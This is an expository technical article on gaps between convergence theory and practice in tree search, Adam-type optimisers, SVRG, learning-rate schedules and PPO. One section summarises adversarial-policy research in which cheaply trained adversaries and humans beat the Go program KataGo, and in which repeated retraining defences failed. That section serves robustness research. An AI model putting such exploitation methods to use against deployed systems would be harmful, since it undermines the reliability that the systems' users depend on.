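Deep Q-learning's update rule comes from an algorithm with a sound convergence proof. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, uses a form of tree search whose original convergence proof was incomplete. Theorists repaired the proof in 2019 by changing a formula that AlphaGo Zero's designers had already changed in a partly similar way. Programs of this kind play far better than any human, but they can lose to opponents that amateurs beat, which should not happen to a program that has converged to best play.

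### Choosing between uncertain options

In a *bandit problem*, a learner repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards it does not know. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A learner that always picks the best average so far may abandon a good option after a little bad luck, while one that tries everything equally wastes most of its trials. The *upper-confidence rule* picks the option with the highest total of

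average reward so far + √(2 ln t / s)

where t counts all trials and s counts trials of this option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks when the learner tries the option and grows slowly when the learner neglects it.

Suppose option A has given an average reward of 0.6 over 90 trials and option B has given 0.4 over 10. A's bonus is 0.32 and B's is 0.96, so the totals are 0.92 and 1.36, and the rule picks B. If the averages stay the same, it picks B 25 times in a row before returning to A. After a million trials, it will have tried B only about 660 times, and the regret will be about 130, out of a possible reward of 600,000.

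The logarithm in the bonus comes from a bound on the average of independent rewards. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of s of them falls short of the true mean by b or more is at most e^(−2sb²). When b equals the bonus, this bound is 1/t⁴, so the average plus the bonus is almost always an upper bound on the option's true value.

### A bandit at every node

In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári applied this rule to planning. In a game tree, each node is a position and each branch is a move. A simulation starts from the current position and takes the branch with the highest total at each node, where t is the number of visits to the node and s is the number of visits to the branch. The simulation ends with a reward, such as the result of the game, which the program uses to update the averages along the path. This algorithm, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied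 to trees), is a popular form of *Monte Carlo tree search*.

Rewards inside a tree depend on the search below them, so they are not independent draws from a fixed source. Suppose a player's move leads to a choice between two continuations, worth 0.9 and 0.1. The move is worth 0.9 because the player can choose the better one, but early simulations try both, so the average starts near 0.5 and rises only as the search below improves. The bonus accounts for unlucky samples but not for this bias. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) summarises how the 2006 proof dealt with the problem. Once the choices below a node settle, its rewards come from a fixed source, so the proof can work up from the bottom of the tree to the root.

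### Trees that defeat the search

Coquelin and Munos (2007) showed in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* that the search can take a very long time to settle. Their example is a deliberately awkward tree, a chain of D steps with an exit at each step. The first exit gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, the second 1 − 2/D, and so on down to 0, but staying to the end gives 1. When D is 20, the first three exits give 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Until the search has reached the end once, every step along the best path looks worse than the exit beside it, by at least 1/D.

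The search continues along the path only when the bonus makes up this difference. If a node needs n visits, its parent needs p visits, where √(2 ln p / n) is at least 1/D, so p is at least e^(n/(2D²)). The same step applies to the parent's parent, with p in place of n. The number of simulations before the search first finds the reward of 1 is therefore a tower of exponentials (e to the power of e to the power of e, and so on) whose height grows with the depth of the tree.

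Coquelin and Munos tried a larger bonus, √(√t / s). The parent then needs at least n²/D⁴ visits, so each level roughly squares the required number of visits instead of exponentiating it. The total is still doubly exponential in the depth. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) later corrected these proofs, which did not properly handle rewards limited to between 0 and 1.

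Coquelin and Munos protected UCT against the worst trees by making the bonus exponentially larger for nodes further from the bottom, so that the totals really are upper bounds with high probability. But their version is much slower on easy trees. Even if one move at the root leads only to rewards of 0 and the other only to rewards of 1, it samples both almost equally for a time exponential in the depth, whereas ordinary UCT would soon concentrate on the better move.

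*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects that such worst-case results do not explain why UCT succeeds in Go with the limited number of simulations available during a game. Presumably the best moves in Go are rarely as hard to find as those in the chain. Coquelin and Munos point to one helpful property, smoothness, meaning that outcomes within the same branch have similar values. As with neural networks trained on real data, the algorithm's success depends on a property of the problem that is not part of the update rule.

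### The repaired proof

The chain does not contradict the 2006 theorem, which guarantees only that the search eventually finds the best move. But Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, showed that the theorem's proof was incomplete. A logarithmic bonus is large enough if the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size, as it does for independent rewards. Kocsis and Szepesvári argued that this holds throughout the tree, but they used a lemma that requires a kind of independence the rewards lack.

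The gap is hard to close because the exponential property fails even in ordinary bandits. The reward that the upper-confidence rule collects is random, since an unlucky start can lead the rule to neglect the best option for a long time. Earlier work cited by Shah and colleagues proved that large shortfalls are more likely than they would be under an exponential law. In a tree, each node passes the reward it collects to its parent, so the problem arises at every level above the lowest.

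Shah and colleagues therefore assumed only that the probability of an error exceeding z times its usual size is at most β/z^ξ, where β and ξ are constants. This bound falls much more slowly than an exponential, so to keep the probability low as t grows, the bonus has to grow like a power of t. They proved that with a bonus of order t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), the property passes from each level to the one above, with different constants, and that the estimate at the root converges. Coquelin and Munos had tried a bonus of this form twelve years earlier and found that the search could still be extremely slow, and the convergence proof does not rule out a doubly exponential wait.

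Later theoretical work has adopted the correction. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) replaces the logarithmic bonus in POMCP, a planner for partly observable situations, and names the result Corrected-POMCP. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) uses a bonus of the same form in a planner that avoids risk. But *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* still bases its convergence proof on the 2006 argument.

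### AlphaGo Zero's bonus

AlphaGo Zero guides its search with a neural network. For each position, the network estimates who will win and gives every move a probability P of being the right one. The search picks the move with the highest total of

average value + c · P · √t / (1 + s)

where c is a constant. If we leave out P and the constants, the three bonuses compare as follows.

| Rule | Bonus | When t rises from 10,000 to 100 million | When s rises 100-fold |
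|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | √(ln t / s) | grows 1.4-fold | shrinks 10-fold |
| Shah and colleagues | t^(1/4)/s^(1/2) | grows 10-fold | shrinks 10-fold |
| AlphaGo Zero | t^(1/2)/s | grows 100-fold | shrinks 100-fold |

Shah and colleagues call AlphaGo Zero's bonus "qualitatively similar" to theirs. This is fair for t, because both bonuses grow like a power of t and so bring the search back to neglected moves much sooner than UCT does. But AlphaGo Zero's bonus depends on s differently from the original and corrected bonuses, which agree with each other. The theorem covers bonuses of the form t^(η(1−η))/s^(1−η), with η at least 1/2 and less than 1. The power of t is therefore at most 1/4 and the power of s at most 1/2. Both powers are larger in AlphaGo Zero's bonus, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

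AlphaGo Zero's bonus also does badly on the chain. Orseau and Munos analysed the case where the network gives both moves the same probability. If D is 20 and c is 4, a node that needs n visits has a parent that needs at least (n/40)². Their inequalities imply that the node eight steps from the root needs at least 4,096 visits, its parent about 10,500, the next node up about 69,000 and the one after that about 3 million. The root needs more than 10¹⁰⁰, although a full tree of depth 20 has only about a million paths. A network that gave the right moves a high probability could avoid this. The program's performance therefore depends heavily on the network, which the chain analysis leaves out.

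The designers do not seem to have derived their formula from a theorem. According to *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025), they described it as a variant of a 2011 bandit rule by Christopher Rosin but never gave a complete proof. The formula differs from Rosin's, and researchers generally assume that the designers found it by experiment. Grill and colleagues offered a justification in 2020. They showed that the search divides its visits between moves in a way that approximately maximises their average value, minus a penalty for departing from the network's probabilities. The penalty shrinks as visits accumulate.

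Weichart then used this explanation to design new rules. He started from a bandit rule that also measures how much each option's rewards vary, and derived versions that include the network's probabilities. Across a range of benchmarks, these matched or outperformed the corresponding rules that ignore variability, without extra computation.

The structure of AlphaGo Zero's search, a bandit at every node with an average and a bonus, came from the analogy, while the exponents seem to have come from trial and error. The partial match with the later theorem is weak evidence that the proved property carried over, because the theorem doesn't cover AlphaGo Zero's formula and AlphaGo Zero's designers were trying to win games, not to guarantee convergence.

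The faulty proof did little harm to designers, who could judge their programs by how often they won. But if anyone used the 2006 theorem to justify trusting a planner, premise 1 of their argument from analogy was unproved for 13 years, although a published proof seemed to establish it.

### A superhuman program and its adversaries

For safety, it matters whether a program trained in this way has weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. Theory about the ideal case is encouraging. The search converges to the best move as the number of simulations grows. Idealised versions of self-play also provably converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player at such an equilibrium has no weakness for an opponent to exploit.

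Wang and colleagues tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which combines tree search and self-play much as AlphaGo Zero does. They trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it, using less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversaries could only make legal moves, but they won more than 97% of games against KataGo when it searched enough to be superhuman. They are otherwise poor players and lose to amateurs.

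People can exploit the weakness too. *Human games*, the research's companion web page, reports that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that used a version of KataGo and was the strongest then available on a popular Go server. Pelrine also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a top human player virtually certain to beat anyone.

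More search helped, but slowly. KataGo lost 97% of games when it examined 4,096 positions per move and still lost 72% when it examined 10 million, about 2,400 times as many. Shah and colleagues' theorem suggests a reason. With n simulations, the error in the estimate at the root is at most

δε₀ + O(n^(−1/2))

Here ε₀ is the largest error in the search's starting values at the bottom of the tree, and δ is below 1 and depends on the tree's depth. More simulations at the same depth reduce only the second term. ε₀ is large if the network badly misjudges even a few positions, however accurate it is elsewhere. The theorem concerns a single decision-maker who discounts later rewards, so applying it to Go is itself an argument by analogy. It does at least identify something to measure, the network's worst error, which a record of wins against ordinary opponents does not reveal.

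Self-play did not find and remove that error, even though some researchers had argued that skill in games like Go becomes more consistent at high levels, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. KataGo is a counterexample, since it beats professionals but loses to adversaries that amateurs can beat. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest that self-play may give a program little incentive to explore, because its only opponent is equally strong and reasons in the same way, and that the program can then settle into habits that work only against itself.

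### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, has been trying to fix the problem since December 2022. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, he started about 0.1% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the known attack was under way. The retrained program could beat the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further until it could beat the new program.

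Tseng and colleagues studied this defence and two others, and none of the three withstood newly trained adversaries. Against the KataGo network from December 2023, a new adversary won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, it won 27% at 65,536 positions. Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, but another adversary then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 positions. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions per move.

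For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn over nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly every attacker it had trained against, but the last attacker, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 positions. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 positions. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the original type was to blame. The new program reached professional level but had the same weakness.

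Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one. Tseng and colleagues say that humans find the differences subtle and can defend about equally well against all of them. The defenders learned to handle the versions in their training but did not generalise reliably to new ones. The defences made some attacks require more computation, particularly when the defender searched more, but the defenders still fell far short of the unexploitable play that theory guarantees in the ideal case.

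No defence published since then appears to have withstood new adversaries. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against KataGo by two games to one. But he started with a two-stone advantage, according to 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the deciding game he had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won that game with cautious, conventional play, so it tested KataGo's ordinary strength rather than the weakness the adversaries exploit.

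A month later Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the strongest Go programs by using a known weakness. He added that this works even when they give the program nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is much weaker evidence than a controlled test, but it is consistent with Pelrine's result and with the failure of the 2024 defences.

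## From convex optimisation to training large models

KataGo's network, deep Q-networks and language models all learn by some form of gradient descent. The theory of gradient descent is older and more complete than the theory of tree search, but its strongest guarantees do not cover the non-convex losses of neural networks. Researchers have still relied on these guarantees to design optimisers (the algorithms that update a network's parameters), choose step sizes and plan how the learning rate changes during training. The results range from a published theorem that was false even for convex losses to a formula that predicts the losses of language models well.

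### What convexity guarantees

Suppose gradient descent takes T steps with learning rate η, starts at a distance D from the best parameters w*, and never meets a gradient longer than G. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, set out the standard argument. Each step changes the squared distance to w* by

−2η ∇L(w)·(w − w*) + η²‖∇L(w)‖²

If the loss is convex, ∇L(w)·(w − w*) is at least L(w) − L(w*), the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. The squared distance starts at D² and cannot fall below zero, so adding up all T steps gives

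average excess loss ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

A large η reduces the first term and a small η reduces the second. The best compromise is η = D/(G√T), which makes the bound DG/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The argument also works on average when each gradient comes from a random batch of data. It works even when the loss function changes at every step, as long as every loss function is convex. In that case it bounds the regret, measured here in loss instead of reward. The regret grows only like √T, so the average per step goes to zero.

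The small linear network from the section on solvable models shows how gradient descent can fail without convexity. With a target of 1, its loss is ½(1 − ab)², which is zero at both a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. If the loss were convex, it would also be zero halfway between them, but at a = b = 0 it is ½. The gradient at that point is zero, so gradient descent started there never moves.

### From AdaGrad to Adam

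Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, wanted an optimiser for data in which the most informative features are rare, such as unusual words in a document. Their method, AdaGrad, gives each parameter its own learning rate:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η gᵢ / √(sum of the squares of all gradients so far for parameter i)

Suppose a word first appears at step 10,000 and produces a gradient of size 1. With η = 1, AdaGrad moves the word's parameter by 1, while gradient descent with the usual decreasing rate of 1/√t moves it by 0.01. Duchi and colleagues proved regret bounds for convex losses that reflect this advantage. For one kind of sparse data with d features, AdaGrad's bound grows like log d · √T, and gradient descent's grows like √d · √T. With a million features, log d is about 14 and √d is 1,000.

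AdaGrad's sum never shrinks, so its learning rates can only fall, and on neural networks they fall too fast. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, therefore used a moving average that gradually forgets old gradients, an idea they took from an earlier method called RMSProp. They combined it with a moving average of the gradient itself. Apart from two small corrections, the update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
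v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ ← θ − α m/√v

Kingma and Ba recommended β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so that v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, mostly reflects the last thousand or so gradients. On film reviews, where most words are rare, Adam learned as fast as AdaGrad. They also published a theorem that Adam's regret on convex losses grows only like √T. They said the theorem did not apply to neural networks, though Adam often did better than other methods on those as well.

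### A counterexample in one dimension

The theorem was false. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) showed in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that its proof assumed the effective learning rate α/√v never rises. This is true of AdaGrad and of gradient descent with a decreasing rate. But in Adam, v falls as a large gradient fades from the moving average, which raises the effective learning rate.

Their counterexample has a single parameter x between −1 and 1. The losses are Cx, −x and −x in rotation, with C greater than 2. Over one cycle they add up to (C − 2)x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1. Reddi and colleagues set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²). If C is 3, then β₂ is 0.1, and after a few cycles v repeats the same three values:

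| Loss | Gradient | v | Step, as a multiple of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | 8.21 | 1.05 to the left |
| −x | −1 | 1.72 | 0.76 to the right |
| −x | −1 | 1.07 | 0.97 to the right |

Gradient descent would move 3 units left and 2 units right in each cycle, so it would drift towards −1. Adam divides the large gradient by nearly its own size, leaving it barely bigger than the small ones. Adam therefore drifts right by 0.68α per cycle and ends at x = 1, the worst point available, where its regret grows by 2 per cycle.

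With β₂ = 0.999, v hardly changes within a cycle, and Adam moves to −1, the correct endpoint. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, Adam fails on some longer cycle. In one test they used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, with a gradient of 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again moved to the wrong endpoint. AdaGrad weights old and new squared gradients equally, so it does not have this problem with rare, informative gradients.

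Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, extended the result to every fixed β₁ and β₂ below 1, and to newer optimisers such as AdamW, which adds weight decay, and Muon, which updates whole weight matrices. They returned to the three-step cycle, with C only slightly above 2. However, their formulas imply that at Adam's default settings C must be below about 2.00005. The regret per step is then less than 0.00004, so this version of the counterexample does almost no harm at these commonly used settings.

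### Why practice hardly changed

Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far so that the effective learning rate cannot rise. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) found that AMSGrad's convergence proof was also faulty, because it treated settings that change over time as equal. The paper gave a corrected proof. Most people kept using Adam. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, values in the region where Reddi and colleagues proved that Adam can fail.

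Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain this by the order in which the problem and the parameters are chosen. In the counterexample, β₁ and β₂ are fixed first and the problem is then constructed so that Adam fails to converge, whereas practitioners tune β₁ and β₂ for a given problem. They proved that for a fixed class of problems, Adam converges if β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the class. With a smaller β₂, it can diverge to infinity. The threshold is higher for smaller batches, so they recommend raising β₂ if Adam does badly with small batches.

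This theorem covers non-convex losses, but it guarantees much less than the original one. Adam approaches points where the gradient is zero, which need not be minima, and if the gradient varies between batches, it only gets near such points. The theorem also requires the loss to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate. An earlier paper, *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (2020), makes the same assumption. Many networks have units with a kink at zero, so their losses are not smooth.

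*Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) proved the first convergence rate for the original Adam on losses that are neither smooth nor convex. The rate is 1/T^(2/13), so halving the bound takes about 90 times as many steps. The proof assumes that the learning rate is multiplied by a fresh random number at every step. Practitioners do not do this, and Liu does not know how to remove the assumption.

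None of these theorems explains why Adam trains language models better than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient of one random batch at a time. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) compared the two on a fixed budget of 1.3 billion tokens. Adam did far better with large batches, but its lead shrank as the batches got smaller, and SGD could win. Some researchers had attributed Adam's advantage to noisy gradients, but smaller batches give noisier gradients, so its lead should have grown. Adam's designers kept AdaGrad's idea but dropped the part its proof depended on, and still got a good optimiser. As with UCT's faulty proof, the error mattered little for design but would have undermined any argument for trusting the algorithm.

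### Variance reduction

Adam's convergence theorem was false for convex losses. SVRG (stochastic variance reduced gradient) has a correct theorem for convex losses, but the predicted gain disappeared on deep networks.

SGD is noisy because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. SVRG occasionally saves a snapshot of the parameters, w̃, and computes the gradient there on the whole dataset. At each later step it uses

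gᵢ(w) − gᵢ(w̃) + (full gradient at w̃)

where gᵢ is the gradient on batch i. On average this equals the true gradient, and if w is close to w̃, most of the noise in the first two terms cancels. For example, suppose the data are the numbers 0 and 10, and the loss for each number a is ½(w − a)². The best w is 5, but there SGD still sees gradients of 5 and −5 and keeps moving. For SVRG, the terms containing a cancel exactly. Its gradient is w − 5 whichever number it draws, so at w = 5 it stops.

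For smooth losses that curve upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere, SVRG's error shrinks by a constant factor with each pass through the data, while SGD's error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% of its starting value therefore takes SGD about 100 times as many steps as reducing it to 1%, but takes SVRG only about twice as many passes.

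In *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning* (2018), Defazio and Bottou applied SVRG to deep convolutional networks for classifying images. Straightforward versions failed, and so did streaming versions, which in theory can handle data augmentation (random changes to training images that make the "whole dataset" hard to define).

The correction can increase the variance. If the gradients on one batch at w and at w̃ each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ². The correction therefore reduces noise only if ρ is above ½. With ρ = 0.3, SVRG has 40% more variance than SGD. In a deep network, the gradients can change so quickly that the snapshot is soon out of date, lowering ρ.

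Multiplying the correction by a coefficient c changes the variance to (1 + c² − 2cρ)σ², which is smallest when c equals ρ. With ρ = 0.3, this gives 9% less variance than SGD. In *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that deeper networks need a weaker correction, and that it needs to weaken further as training goes on. With a coefficient that decreased steadily during training, SVRG reached a lower training loss than the baseline on several image datasets.

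Variance reduction came to language models a year later. In *MARS*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined a scaled correction with AdamW and other optimisers, and the method consistently outperformed AdamW in training GPT-2 models. *MARS-M* (2025) reports steady gains from adding the correction to a version of Muon. However, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses only an approximate form of MARS, which avoids computing a second gradient at each step by comparing gradients from different batches. The noise in these gradients does not cancel as it does in SVRG, so this form keeps the motivation for the original proof but little of the proof itself.

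### Training at the edge of stability

Classical theory also limits the step size η. If the loss is ½hw², where h is the curvature, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηh, which shrinks w only if h is below 2/η. With η = 0.1, this threshold is 20. If the curvature is 19, w is multiplied by −0.9, so it changes sign at every step but shrinks towards zero. At a curvature of 21 the factor is −1.1, and w grows 117-fold in 50 steps. The standard theorem for smooth losses in general therefore requires the curvature to stay below 2/η everywhere.

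*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) measured the *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, while training networks on the whole dataset at each step. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stayed near that value. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over longer ones. On CIFAR-10, keeping the sharpness below 2/η would have required unreasonably small steps.

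The calculation with ½hw² treats the curvature as fixed, but in a network it depends on the other parameters. We can see the effect in a loss with two parameters, ½y(x² − 1), where y is the curvature in the x direction. Gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηy)x
y ← y + ½η(1 − x²)

While x is close to zero, y rises steadily. Once y passes 2/η, x starts to swing back and forth by growing amounts. When the swings exceed 1, the second equation makes y fall. After y drops below 2/η, the swings shrink and y starts to rise again. The instability therefore brings the curvature back to where training is stable.

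*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) uses this mechanism to make predictions for real networks. A central flow is a smooth curve that follows the average path of gradient descent without its oscillations. When the sharpness reaches the threshold 2/η, the theory sets the size of the oscillation so that its downward push on the sharpness exactly cancels the upward drift. The predicted sharpness then stays at 2/η, whereas in real training it overshoots and then oscillates before settling. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the overshoot by giving the size of the oscillation its own equation, so that this size lags behind the sharpness.

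The newest account, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), compares several such flows with gradient descent on three types of network. One of them, the stable flow, serves as a baseline. The others settle at the curvature threshold and track gradient descent orders of magnitude more closely than the baseline does. The match becomes less steady once the curvature reaches the threshold in a second direction.

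These experiments use the whole dataset at every step, whereas developers of large models use batches. The 2021 paper suggests that something similar may happen with SGD, but that sharpness is probably not the quantity that settles. Even so, the case shows that an analogy can fail in a way that checking assumptions in advance would probably miss. The theorem treats the curvature as a property of the problem and requires the user to choose a step size that fits it, but in a network the curvature adjusts to the step size. Someone could therefore measure the sharpness before training and correctly confirm the assumption, even though it would become false soon afterwards.

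### A convex bound that fits real loss curves

Developers usually lower the learning rate during training. A common choice is the cosine schedule, which follows half a cosine wave down to near zero. Another, *warmup-stable-decay*, keeps the rate constant after a short warmup and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown, when the loss suddenly drops. People found both schedules mostly by experiment.

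Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared them with a bound for convex losses that need not be smooth. Let ηₖ be the learning rate at step k, let Sₖ be the sum of the rates from step k to the end, and let Qₖ be the sum of their squares. If the gradients are no longer than G on average, the expected excess loss after T steps is at most

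D²/(2S₁) + (G²/2) [ Q₁/S₁ + Σₖ (ηₖ/Sₖ₊₁)(Qₖ/Sₖ) ]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to T − 1. Without that sum, this is the earlier bound on the average loss, generalised to a changing learning rate. The sum is the extra cost of using the final parameters instead of an average of all the parameters along the way.

With a constant rate, this extra term grows like the logarithm of T, but a cooldown removes the logarithm. After 50,000 steps, with the best learning rate for each schedule, the bound is about 3.5 DG/√T for a constant rate, 2.2 DG/√T with a cooldown over the last fifth of training, and 2.0 DG/√T if the rate decreases linearly from the start.

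Plotted over time, the bound closely resembles the loss curves of a 210-million-parameter language model, including the sudden drop. It also correctly implies that the best learning rate shrinks like 1/√T, and that the best peak rate for the cosine schedule is about twice the best rate for warmup-stable-decay. The more common bounds in the literature, on the best loss so far, do not have the shape of these loss curves.

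Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to choose learning rates. They had tuned a learning rate for 50,000 steps and wanted to continue to 100,000 or 200,000. According to the bound, they should cut the rate to 52.5% or 37.5% of its value after step 40,000. In models with 124 million and 210 million parameters, this lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate alone, roughly as much as 6–7% more training would have. The bound also implied that a straight-line schedule needs about twice the learning rate of one with a 20% cooldown. A sweep over learning rates for the smaller model matched this prediction almost perfectly.

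Bu and colleagues took the formula further from its proof. Nobody knows D, G or the minimum loss of a real network, so they treated these as constants to fit. In one test they fitted them to the first half of a training run and predicted the second half accurately. For schedules that decrease suitably, the formula simplifies to

final loss ≈ L∞ + Q/√T

if the peak learning rate is proportional to 1/√T. Here L∞ and Q are fitted constants for each model size. They found the best rate in short runs of a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters and carried it over to longer runs and larger models. The formula held over an 80-fold increase in training length and, with a model of 7 billion parameters, a 70-fold increase in size. This complements μP, whose learning rates do not transfer reliably between runs of different lengths.

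### Why the bound works without its assumptions

The theorem assumes a convex loss and SGD, but most of these experiments trained neural networks with AdamW or Muon. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain the match, and Bu and colleagues list the same gap among their limitations. There are at least three partial explanations.

Bu and colleagues point out that the proof only needs its inequality to hold between points on the training path, and between those points and the best parameters, which is a weaker condition than convexity. The two-parameter loss ½(1 − ab)² can come to meet this condition during training. If a and b start out equal and small, the inequality between the current point and the minimum at a = b = 1 fails at first, but holds once both pass 1/3. Between points on the path, it holds once both pass about 0.58. From then on the loss is convex along the path, although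 not as a whole. Bu and colleagues cite measurements of real networks that fit this pattern. Early in training the loss curves strongly downwards in many directions, but this soon fades and upward curvature dominates.

The bound also does not use the assumption that fails at the edge of stability. It limits the length of the gradients but not the curvature, so it does not matter if the sharpness is at 2/η. Going through the proof, as Bartha recommends, would have helped here by favouring the theory of non-smooth losses over that of smooth ones, even though the smooth theory gives stronger guarantees.

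Finally, fitting the constants makes the test easier to pass. The original bound limits the size of the loss, while the fitted formula predicts only the shape of the loss curve. That shape could arise from many processes in which a high learning rate makes fast progress but leaves the parameters jittering, and a lower one lets them settle. Schaipp and colleagues found the sudden drop in a convex problem with two parameters, and only when the gradients did not shrink to zero. Others have explained the same drop by a non-convex landscape shaped like a river valley. The match is therefore good evidence for the formula but weak evidence that the loss is nearly convex.

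When a model overfits badly, the formula still predicts its training loss but not its test loss, which limits what anyone can infer from the formula. Researchers also disagree about the 1/√T rule for learning rates. The theory sets the exponent at 0.5, but published estimates range from 0 to 0.7. *Universal scaling law* (2026) supports the rule and reports that when training runs at different scales follow it, their loss curves collapse onto a single curve.

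## PPO and invariant risk minimisation: two methods their theory does not explain

The convex bound in the last section fits the loss curves of networks that break its assumptions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which developers widely use to train language models with reinforcement learning, also came from a bound, but that bound describes the algorithm's behaviour much less well. PPO works, though apparently not for the reason its designers first gave. Invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning predictors that still work under distribution shift, has a correct theorem by contrast, but the property it guarantees did not reliably hold when researchers applied the method to neural networks.

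### How far a policy can move

Q-learning picks actions by comparing estimated values. *Policy gradient* methods instead adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when they turn out better than usual. The *advantage* of an action in a given state is how much more total reward the agent can expect from taking it than from following its current policy.

Suppose an agent with policy π is considering a new policy π′. The exact change in its expected reward is the discounted sum of the advantages along the path that π′ would take, but the agent has data only from π. It can calculate an approximation, L(π′), by combining the choices π′ would make with the states that π visits. The approximation is accurate when π′ is close to π, because similar policies visit similar states.

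In 2002 Kakade and Langford bounded the error of this approximation for policies that mix the old policy with another one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any policy that assigns probabilities to actions:

expected reward of π′ ≥ L(π′) − C · (largest divergence between π and π′ in any state)

C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the size of the largest advantage, γ is the discount, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If π′ equals π, the right-hand side is the current expected reward. An agent that maximises the right-hand side at every step therefore never lowers its expected reward.

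With γ = 0.99, C is about 39,600ε. Another version of the theorem replaces the divergence with α², where α is the largest share of probability that moves between actions in any state. L can then rise by at most 200αε, while the penalty is 39,600εα², so the theorem guarantees an improvement only for steps with α below about 0.5%. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that steps based on this penalty would be very small.

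### From a penalty to clipping

Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a limit on the divergence, called a *trust region*. It limits the average divergence over the states the agent visits instead of the largest, because a separate limit for every state would be impractical. Schulman and colleagues called the average a "heuristic approximation" and found that it worked about as well as the maximum in their experiments.

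The theorem is vacuous at the step sizes people then used. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues trained TRPO on a simulated humanoid robot with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.07. A step that uses the whole limit has a penalty of at least 2,770ε, and L can rise by at most 200ε, so the theorem allows expected reward to fall by more than 2,500ε. But no change of policy could reduce it by more than 100ε, because each action loses at most ε and the discounts add up to 100. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proved a guarantee for the average divergence, but that guarantee only limits how much reward a step can lose.

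TRPO also needs information about curvature, which is expensive for large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps. If r is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A is the estimated advantage, PPO maximises the average of

min( rA, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) A )

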